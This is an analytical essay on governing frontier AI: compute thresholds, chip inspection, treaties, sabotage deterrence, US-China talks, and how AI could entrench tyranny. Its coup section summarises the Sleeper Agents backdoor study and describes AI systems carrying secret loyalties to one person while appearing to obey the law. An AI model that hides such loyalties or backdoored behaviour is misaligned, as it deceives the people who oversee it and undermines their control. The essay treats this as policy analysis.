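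Chips are easier to track than plutonium in one respect, because inspectors can count them individually. Plutonium in a reprocessing plant is dissolved in liquid, and inspectors can measure it only approximately. At a large plant that handles eight tonnes a year, a 1% error could leave 80 kilograms unaccounted for, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a bomb. But small gaps in a chip count still matter. If a country has a million Nvidia H100s and inspectors cannot find 1% of them, the missing 10,000 could perform 10^26 operations in about nine and a half months, which is roughly the scale of the largest training runs that lawmakers have tried to regulate.

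This estimate assumes that each H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its maximum. The number of chips a forbidden run requires is then

chips = operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 × seconds of training)

The table applies this to a run of sixty days, allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling.

| Limit on training (operations) | Chips needed to reach it | Electricity | Where inspectors would have to look |
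|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 48,000 | 67 megawatts | Very large data centres |
| 10^25 | 4,800 | 6.7 megawatts | Most commercial data centres |
| 10^24 | 480 | 670 kilowatts | Universities and mid-sized companies |
| 10^23 | 48 | 67 kilowatts | Ordinary server rooms |
| 10^22 | 5 | 7 kilowatts | Offices and homes |

The largest site in the table uses about as much electricity as 50,000 American homes, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. The chips for the smallest fit in one server and draw about as much power as an electric car charger. A violator can also use fewer chips for longer. For example, 7,900 H100s running for a year would be enough for 10^26 operations. Splitting the work among several sites can also hide it. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging little data.

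### Finding out what the chips are doing

Most large data centers will be legal, so inspectors need to know how the chips are being used as well as how many there are. The same chips can answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model.

In one possible method, each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on, a short code that would change if the weights did. The company later gives inspectors a record of its training. The inspectors repeat a small, randomly chosen part of that training on a machine they trust and check whether the fingerprints match. They do not have to take the weights away, which reduces the risk of the weights leaking to the company's rivals.

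Random checks work well against large violations. If a fraction f of all chip-hours goes to forbidden work, and each check reliably identifies the work it samples, then k checks find at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a company has a million chips, a run that uses 48,000 of them takes up 4.8% of the chip-hours, and inspectors would need 61 checks to have a 95% chance of catching it. A run that uses 480 chips takes up 0.048%, and they would need about 6,200 checks. With a lower limit, inspectors would therefore have to visit more sites and monitor each one more closely.

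### Why operations are a poor measure of danger

The main difficulty with compute limits is that they measure the computation used in training, while the danger comes from what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit at that level would have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders without access to Anthropic's records might well have accused the company of breaking a limit it had kept.

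An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations used in training, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models by the same figure. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, which covers more models. Either threshold would have to fall about sixfold a year to keep pace with improvements in training methods. Within three years, inspectors who began with very large data centres would have to monitor much smaller ones, and eventually ordinary server rooms.

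A fixed limit would still slow progress because compute is, as Kaplan also says, "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Suppose that without a limit, developers would triple their training compute each year while better methods made the same compute six times as effective. The effective size of the largest runs would then grow eighteenfold a year without a limit and sixfold with one. Growth under the limit might be slower still if researchers also had less compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. To stop growth, states would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research into better methods. Restricting research would mean monitoring scientists and what they publish, which is much more intrusive than monitoring buildings.

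Counting only the computation used in the first, largest stage of training would also miss models such as GLM-5.3, which improved on its predecessor entirely through further training. A good rule would count the computation used in every stage, but some later training is hard to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its successes. Generating those attempts can take most of the computation, and from outside it looks very similar to running the model for customers.

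Some people therefore want to limit ability directly. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually comes next, p₂ to the second and so on, its perplexity over N words is

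exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

Inspectors could calculate a model's perplexity in an afternoon, without asking how many chips the company used. Perplexity would also reflect better methods, which a count of operations misses. Kaplan objected that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The objection is strong, because a developer can make a model worse at predicting ordinary text without making it worse at hacking. A perplexity limit on GLM-5.3's base model, for instance, would have missed all of the model's gains in hacking.

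Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but they can only be run once the model exists, and testers need enough access to bring out its full ability. A workable agreement would probably use compute to decide which developers to inspect, then test their models to decide which ones to allow. Developers below the compute threshold would escape both inspection and testing, so the threshold would need to be well below the level at which models are expected to become dangerous.

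### A treaty that stops development

Several researchers want a treaty under which states would halt AI development above some limit until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The treaty would delay useful medicines and other benefits, cost investors a lot of money, and require the United States to give up its lead. Its supporters accept these drawbacks because they think continuing the AI race is more dangerous.

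The treaty would also have to deal with countries that leave. In nuclear diplomacy, "breakout time" is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb after it stops obeying the rules. The 2015 agreement with Iran cut the country's installed centrifuges by about two thirds and its stock of enriched uranium by 98%, which lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year and would have given other governments that long to respond.

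AI chips allow almost no breakout time. A million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about three days and 10^24 in 42 minutes. Real runs would take longer, since nobody can use that many chips on one job without waste, but OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A country would need a full year to reach 10^26 only if it had no more than about 7,900 H100s. A treaty that leaves today's data centres in place therefore needs a way to enforce its limits faster than diplomacy can. One candidate is a chip that stops working without regular coded permission, which Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a defence against smuggling. Whoever issues the codes could switch off a country's data centres by withholding them.

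Punishing a breach is no easier. The United Nations Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, but the United States and China can each veto them. If either country broke the treaty, the only real penalty would be whatever the other could impose on its own.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers may already restrain each other in this way. They call the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals will see this as a threat to their survival and sabotage the project. Because states expect this response, none of them tries. The sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, the rivals could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and in the end bomb it.

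To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to state clearly which projects would provoke which response. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds, while its purpose is still in doubt. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability q that a foreign project is about to give its owner decisive power. Let L be the loss it would then suffer, and C the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. If sabotage always works, it pays when

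q × L > C

If a government thinks losing the race would be fifty times as bad as attacking a rival's project, a suspicion of just over 2% is enough to justify an attack. The more it fears losing, the less evidence it needs. It may also fail to detect a hidden project, whose owner then has little reason to fear sabotage. Inspections would help prevent both errors, so deterrence works better as a way to enforce an agreement with inspections than as a substitute for one.

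Sabotage also causes only a temporary delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. A developer with backup copies of its weights and code could resume work as soon as it found other chips. Threats of sabotage would not deter terrorists, because they have no data centres to lose.

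### One project for everyone

A joint international project would remove the race by doing all frontier development in one organisation, with staff from many countries. Members could see everything inside the project, but inspectors would still have to look for secret competitors elsewhere, so it would also need all the monitoring and enforcement that a treaty limit requires.

Governments considered a similar plan for nuclear technology in 1946. That June, the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect the rest. No country could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before inspections began, and refused to give up its veto.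 The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The dispute over who moves first would return with AI. An American government would want inspectors in Chinese data centres before it shared its best models, and China would be reluctant to reveal its position while the Americans kept their lead. A joint project limited to the United States and its allies would avoid the dispute, but it would leave China outside with a strong reason to race.

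### How the world stopped at nine nuclear states

Nuclear weapons spread to only a few countries after the Baruch Plan failed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. States limited the spread without a world government, mainly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

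About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It allows five of them to keep nuclear weapons, and the rest promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare each country's records with the material they find, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. The inspections cover about 1,300 facilities and other locations. If a state breaks the rules, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

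The system has failed several times. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors later gained the right to visit more places and take environmental samples. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty's successes are also partly due to American security guarantees, which gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want their own bombs.

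Frontier AI has few suppliers and large facilities, two of the conditions that made nuclear control possible. Michael O'Hanlon doubts the second condition in a reply published with Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese experts. He writes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive footprint that makes arms control easier, and that nobody has managed to design a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention. He is right that a server running a stolen model lacks such a footprint, but a site with 48,000 chips has one.

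The leading powers also share an interest in keeping others from building dangerous AI, as they did with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China both said that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They could agree on that without trusting each other much.

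Each new nuclear bomb needs more plutonium or highly enriched uranium, whereas anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them. An inspector can show that uranium is missing from a store, but the same kind of check would not reveal that weights had been copied, because the original file stays in place.

AI also lacks a clear line between civil and military use. Most nuclear power stations run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, while weapons usually require about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference from a sample. But the same AI model may help design both a vaccine and a pathogen. Most countries could also give up nuclear weapons without losing much income, whereas AI is becoming part of nearly every industry.

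The nuclear precedent therefore supports an agreement that limits who builds the largest systems. It gives much less reason to expect that an agreement could keep a fixed capability from spreading for decades, because no treaty has ever had to control a weapon that people can send by email and whose cost falls sixfold each year.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

The United States and China have agreed on very little that anyone could inspect. At the September summit in Washington, they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, work on crisis communication between their armed forces, and hold a separate dialogue on AI in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)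 reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An inspector could hardly check this, because a single setting may determine whether a weapon waits for an officer's approval. Even if the weapon does wait, an officer who approves every suggestion within a second is only nominally involved.

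Trump also said that he and Xi both favoured some framework for AI, at least at a "minimal level". When asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump had warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

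An incident channel is still useful because it could stop one government from mistaking an accident, or an attack by criminals, for an attack by the other. It requires no inspectors and reveals few secrets, which is probably why the two sides could agree on it.

### What they might do together about terrorists

Unofficial talks have gone into more detail about misuse by people outside government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought American and Chinese experts together since 2019 to discuss AI and national security. Chan, one of the American participants, suggests that the two countries agree on common safeguards for the models that companies offer, especially against help with hacking and with chemical or biological weapons, because attackers will otherwise choose the country with the weaker rules. Chan also suggests that the governments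 could share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including the prompts they used and how they behaved, and could set up emergency hotlines in case a group attacks one country and makes it look as though the other was responsible.

Qi Haotian, a Chinese participant, broadly agrees, but sets conditions. Cooperation should address specific dangers, such as pathogen design and attacks on hospitals or banks, so that the two governments do not first have to agree about politics. It should begin with small steps that build trust, such as each country adopting similar safeguards on AI answers to chemical and biological questions. It should not hold back poorer countries. Qi wants governments to improve their capacity to handle misuse rather than place broad limits on the spread of AI.

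That last condition rules out much of what advocates of restriction want. The measures that both participants support would not change the number of capable actors. They would make it harder to misuse a model that a company runs, but not one that a terrorist has downloaded.

A narrower agreement might satisfy Qi and still deal with downloads. The two governments could require developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons, and forbid them to publish the weights of any that do. Amodei has suggested that China might accept tests of this kind. Such a rule would be unusually easy to verify, because either government could download a newly published model and test it without sending inspectors. But a breach would already be irreversible by the time the other government discovered it, so each would have to trust the other to test models properly before release.

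O'Hanlon supports sharing information about dangerous people and screening customers who want advanced equipment for making DNA. But he expects such efforts to work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose instead of using advanced technology against each other. He therefore ends by arguing, in what he calls a provocation, that China and Taiwan should find a mutually acceptable form of coexistence within the lifetimes of most of his readers.

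## How control over AI could become lasting tyranny

If an agreement left only a few governments or companies with the strongest AI, they could abuse their power, though the abuse might not last. The deadliest regimes of the twentieth century either fell or softened within a few decades. AI makes permanent tyranny more likely if it removes whatever made those regimes fall or soften.

### From concentrated power to lock-in

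Concentration of power means very few people or bodies can impose their decisions on everyone else. It can be legal and brief. In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed one man dictator for up to six months. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, won a battle and resigned after about two weeks. But in 44 BC the Senate made Julius Caesar dictator for life.

Under authoritarian rule, a leader or party suppresses opponents but leaves much of private life alone. Francisco Franco banned rival parties and jailed dissidents in Spain, but in the later decades of his rule, people who stayed out of politics could mostly live as they liked.

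Totalitarian regimes try to direct all of social and private life and allow no organised opposition. Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China are the standard examples. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that such regimes wanted to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of the state, and resorted to terror because people resist that. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

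Lock-in means that a regime, or some other state of affairs, is nearly impossible to reverse. No government has achieved it. North Korea may have come closest, because the Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has managed two successions. A locked-in regime need not be totalitarian. A world authority that only inspected data centres would also count if nobody could ever remove it.

### What ended totalitarian regimes

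Military defeat ended Nazi Germany, and Caplan sees no sign that Hitler would otherwise have lost power at home. The Soviet Union and China changed after their most brutal leaders, Stalin and Mao, died. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping let farming in China become private in all but name. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms ended in the collapse of the state.

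Caplan argues that these systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems didn't work. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good.

Succession is therefore the weak point. If leaders rule for 25 years on average, a regime goes through forty successions in a thousand years. If each has a 10% chance of bringing a reformer to power, the regime has only a 1.5% chance of never having one. To have a 50% chance, it would need to cut the risk at each succession to 1.7%.

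Successors to totalitarian leaders often lost faith because they could compare their country with others. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they saw that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as Communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to overthrow it at little risk. Caplan concludes that totalitarian rule would be much more stable if the rest of the world were totalitarian too. A single world state could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian states could also last, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, because none of them would make the others look bad.

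Caplan expected better surveillance to make little difference, since the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The regime's real problem was officials who hid their doubts until they reached the top. He worried more about brain scans that could expose such doubts, genetic tests or engineering that could produce obedient people, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Some of these technologies might make a totalitarian regime less violent, because people who want to obey don't need to be terrorised.

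### Caplan's estimate

Caplan guessed the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His guess depends heavily on how many countries there are.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality is cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
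| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

If the number of countries could only stay the same or fall to one, an overall estimate of 5% would imply about a 20% chance that the world unites. Caplan expected unification to be gradual and peaceful, as in the European Union, and thought fear of global dangers could speed it up. In a 2008 Econlib post, he warned that people who want a world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a worse catastrophe.

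These numbers are one person's judgement, and no data can confirm them. They also apply only partly to restricting AI. An inspectorate for data centres would leave the number of countries unchanged, but an inspectorate that could overrule any government on security would be much closer to a world state.

In a footnote, Caplan reports two objections from Bostrom. The first is that a democratic world government might be better than the present system at preventing a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that such a government would have at least a modest chance of decaying, and that no free country would then be left outside it. The second is that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subjugate the others without anyone's consent. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that. The short delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones supports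 him, but nonproliferation is meant to lengthen that delay, which would weaken his reply.

A tyranny might also be bad at preventing the disasters that justified it. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan notes that people in such regimes are afraid to report bad news. An engineer who finds a fault in a dictator's AI might keep quiet for the same reason. Caplan concedes that totalitarian states can be very effective once they take a goal seriously, as Stalin's regime was when it rapidly developed nuclear weapons.

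### Fewer people who can refuse

Dictators have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained Gorbachev and tried to take power. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could free rulers from their dependence on people's cooperation. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and weapons designers, a leader can replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to seize power this way, even in an established democracy.

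Suppose a coup requires the help of 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody raises the alarm is 0.6%. If AI replaces 90 of them, that chance rises to 60%. So although a large number of capable actors is dangerous, the same arithmetic protects people from rulers who need many helpers, since one unwilling person may be enough to expose a coup. Real plotters choose accomplices they trust, so the protection is weaker than in this example.

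Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. Someone inside a laboratory, or a foreign spy, could train an AI system to serve one person while it appears to obey the law. An army might then buy the system and put it in charge of drones or communications. If AI systems help build the next generation, they could pass on the secret loyalty, and there would be fewer human engineers to notice it.

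Some evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Helping with a coup would be much harder than reacting to a date, because the system would have to recognise the right moment and avoid detection until then.

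Exclusive access is a further danger. A few people inside a company or government could run thousands of copies of a model far stronger than any available to others, using them to plan strategy, break into networks and design weapons. Laboratories already offer their best hacking models only to selected customers, which is a sensible precaution against criminals. But if legislators and courts also have only weaker models, they may be unable to tell what the people they oversee are doing.

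The argument is least convincing about physical force. People staging a coup have to hold streets and buildings as well as computer networks, so a country whose army is still mostly human keeps much of the old protection against coups. That protection shrinks as armies automate, and competition with foreign armies gives them a strong reason to do so.

### Surveillance that machines can read

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens, and a large network of informants. They still could not read or listen to everything. If 16 million people each spoke and wrote 20,000 words a day, and an AI system could read a million words for ten cents, reading it all would cost about $12 million a year. Recording it would cost more, but phones already carry much of what people write and say.

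AI that can read messages cheaply also affects Caplan's argument that surveillance adds little to a regime's lifespan. A dictator could use it to monitor the party's own officials, whose messages, travel and friendships might reveal doubts they hide in public. This falls well short of a brain scan and would produce many errors. If 100 of 10,000 officials are secret sceptics and the system judges each official correctly 90% of the time, it will flag 90 sceptics and 990 loyal officials. A democracy could not run a civil service that way, but Stalin's purges suggest that a dictator might accept the errors.

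### Goals that outlive the founders

Even a regime that picks loyal successors may drift from its original goals, because each generation reinterprets what the last one wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AI could stop this drift. They conclude that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and to build institutions that competently pursue them for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

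The founders would begin by recording their goals in a digital form detailed enough to settle new questions, such as an AI system trained to judge cases as they would. Centuries later, officials could ask the same system about a new case and get the founders' answer, whereas people reading a written constitution have to argue about what its authors meant.

The regime would then store many copies in different places and regularly compare them, restoring any copy that differed from the majority. If each of nine copies had an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, the chance that most of them would be corrupted at once would be about one in 80 million. The same method could protect the AI systems that run the police and the army, with older systems testing each new one before it gets any power.

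Copying preserves any mistakes in the founders' goals, so they would have to get those goals right at the start. They would also need to solve alignment, or they might lose control to their own AI systems. The regime would have to be strong enough that no foreign power or rebellion could destroy it.

*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, ranks the problem somewhat below its highest priorities because it would require several unlikely steps. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then make its dominance permanent. If each step independently had a 10% chance, the chance of both would be 1%. But a regime that came to dominate through superior AI would already have much of what it needed to stay in power. If that raised the chance of the second step to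 50%, the chance of both would be 5%.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

Economists have measured whether AI helps an existing regime control protest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news records of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with data on almost three million government contracts. About 28,000 of these were between public security agencies and companies that make facial-recognition AI.

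Unrest led security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies' purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues used differences in weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather in the street, but otherwise gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. This method raised the estimate to between 0.35 and 0.38.

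Measuring whether the purchases worked was harder, because the police buy AI where they expect unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and found that it had a smaller effect in places that already had more AI. A stock of security AI one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half.

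AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This makes it less likely that the places with more AI were simply better governed. But the police chose where to put their systems, and the main estimate is not very precise. In two of its four versions, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Beraja and colleagues also say their results do not mean China owes its stability mainly to AI.

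They also found that police departments that bought more AI hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of the new officers worked at desks. This is a small shift in the direction that Davidson and colleagues fear. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for ordinary businesses. In this industry at least, repression helped technical progress, although Caplan expected tight control to slow it down.

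*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. It also found that these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This is a correlation, and governments that were already becoming more repressive may have sought out the technology. Democracies also use surveillance AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which examines how AI systems enable authoritarianism, cites a trial of live facial recognition by London's police as well as cameras in Russian subways.

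This research is much stronger evidence that AI helps a government control crowds than that AI would make a regime permanent. If Caplan is right, the main threat to Stalin's and Mao's systems came from reformers who rose through the ruling party, not from crowds. Nobody has yet measured whether AI can keep such reformers from rising.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that wants AI for repression may have to get it from a private company, and the company can refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to recount a 2026 dispute that gives some indication of how much a refusal can achieve. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Defense Secretary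 Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

*Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) summarises the government's main argument, which is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The democratic case for this is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company, and that the Pentagon was asking only for uses the law allows. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its terms would in effect have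 given a private company a veto over national defence.

Anthropic sees the Pentagon's supply risk designation as punishment. In its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argues that the government skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It also says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that other American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. A promise to obey the law may also protect people less than it seems to, because legislators wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read everyone's messages.

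The courts have reached different results. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Because the cases concern different laws, both rulings can stand for now.

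On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

So far the refusal has lost Anthropic a customer without preventing the Pentagon from using AI as it likes. A government needs only one willing supplier. If each developer had an independent 80% chance of refusing an abusive request, a lone developer would block it 80% of the time, but five developers would all refuse only 33% of the time. Having more developers therefore weakens the veto, but it also makes secrecy harder, because every company that refuses can tell the public why. Independent developers seem more useful for alerting the public to abuse than for stopping a determined state. Anthropic's refusal brought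 the dispute before two courts, whereas an official who objected inside a single government project might just have lost the job.

Anthropic's conditions were also narrow. The surveillance clause protected Americans and left the rest of the world to other safeguards.

### Whether more states would protect freedom

Having many powerful states makes it less likely that everyone will live under tyranny, but does not by itself reduce the share of people who do, on average. Suppose each state has a 50% chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. On average, half of humanity will then live under tyranny, whether there are two equally large states or a hundred. If the states' fates are independent, the chance that nobody is free is 25% with two states and 0.1% with ten. The fates of states that buy the same surveillance systems and copy each other's methods are not independent, so the true figure for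 ten would be higher.

Competition can also push states towards tyranny. In 1931 Stalin told industrial managers that the Soviet Union was fifty to a hundred years behind the advanced countries and would be crushed unless it caught up within ten years. He used this danger to justify a brutal pace of industrialisation. Governments racing to build AI could use a similar argument to take over private laboratories, silence critics and hand military decisions to machines. Caplan notes that foreign enemies help totalitarian regimes keep up their ideological fervour, which is why the three states in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* benefit from their endless war.

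Rival states have protected people by giving them somewhere to flee. More than 2.5 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, when its government built the Berlin Wall to stop them. In September 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, tens of thousands escaped that way, and the Wall opened two months later. Competition between states for people and investment can also lead governments to treat their citizens better, and it lets people see which policies work.

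AI could weaken each of these protections. A ruler whose economy runs on AI loses little when workers leave. A regime that cuts itself off might no longer stagnate, since its own AI systems could do the research it once had to get from abroad. Its officials would then never need to see a freer country. Automated defences could make foreign intervention too dangerous. A closed regime would still need chips, so governments that control the supply would have some influence over the regime, at least until it could make its own.

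These protections come from independent countries that people can move to, learn from or ask for help. A terrorist cell with a dangerous model offers none of these protections, so keeping such groups from getting a dangerous model does little to reduce freedom in itself, as long as enforcement does not bring the remaining countries under one authority.

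## Limits on the authority that enforces an agreement

An inspection agency that can stop any forbidden training run might also be able to rule, unless something confines it to that job. Proposed limits include narrow legal mandates, inspections that reveal very little, and locks that need several keys. Governments have applied some of these limits to weapons inspectors and intelligence agencies, with mixed results.

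### What the vulnerable world argument supports

Bostrom's argument for stronger policing and global governance is narrower than his Panopticon might suggest. It supports only enough policing for states to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and only enough global governance to solve problems between states that would otherwise devastate civilisation, such as great-power wars and arms races in weapons of mass destruction. An authority built for these purposes would not need power over taxes or religion.

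Majority disapproval is by itself a poor test of what an authority should forbid. In 1958, 94% of Americans told Gallup they disapproved of marriages between white and black people. Bostrom mostly has in mind acts that more than 99% of people oppose, but a safer rule would also require that the act could kill a great many people. Releasing a plague meets both conditions, but training a large AI model usually meets neither, so a limit on training has to rest on the argument about cooperation between states.

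The restriction also defines the authority's purpose but does little to limit its capabilities. Cameras that can spot someone growing a virus can also spot someone printing leaflets. Bostrom's argument even allows for a dominant superpower that imposes a rescue plan on everyone else in an emergency, and nobody outside that superpower could enforce any limit on it.

### A mandate that covers only large sites

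In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues examine how governments could regulate AI through its chips. They warn that central control over compute could expose private and commercial secrets, and that hackers could take over a system for switching chips off remotely. Companies might also capture the regulator, and a government could use its control to suppress dissent.

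Their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a rule that covers only runs of at least that size doesn't affect households, university laboratories or small start-ups.

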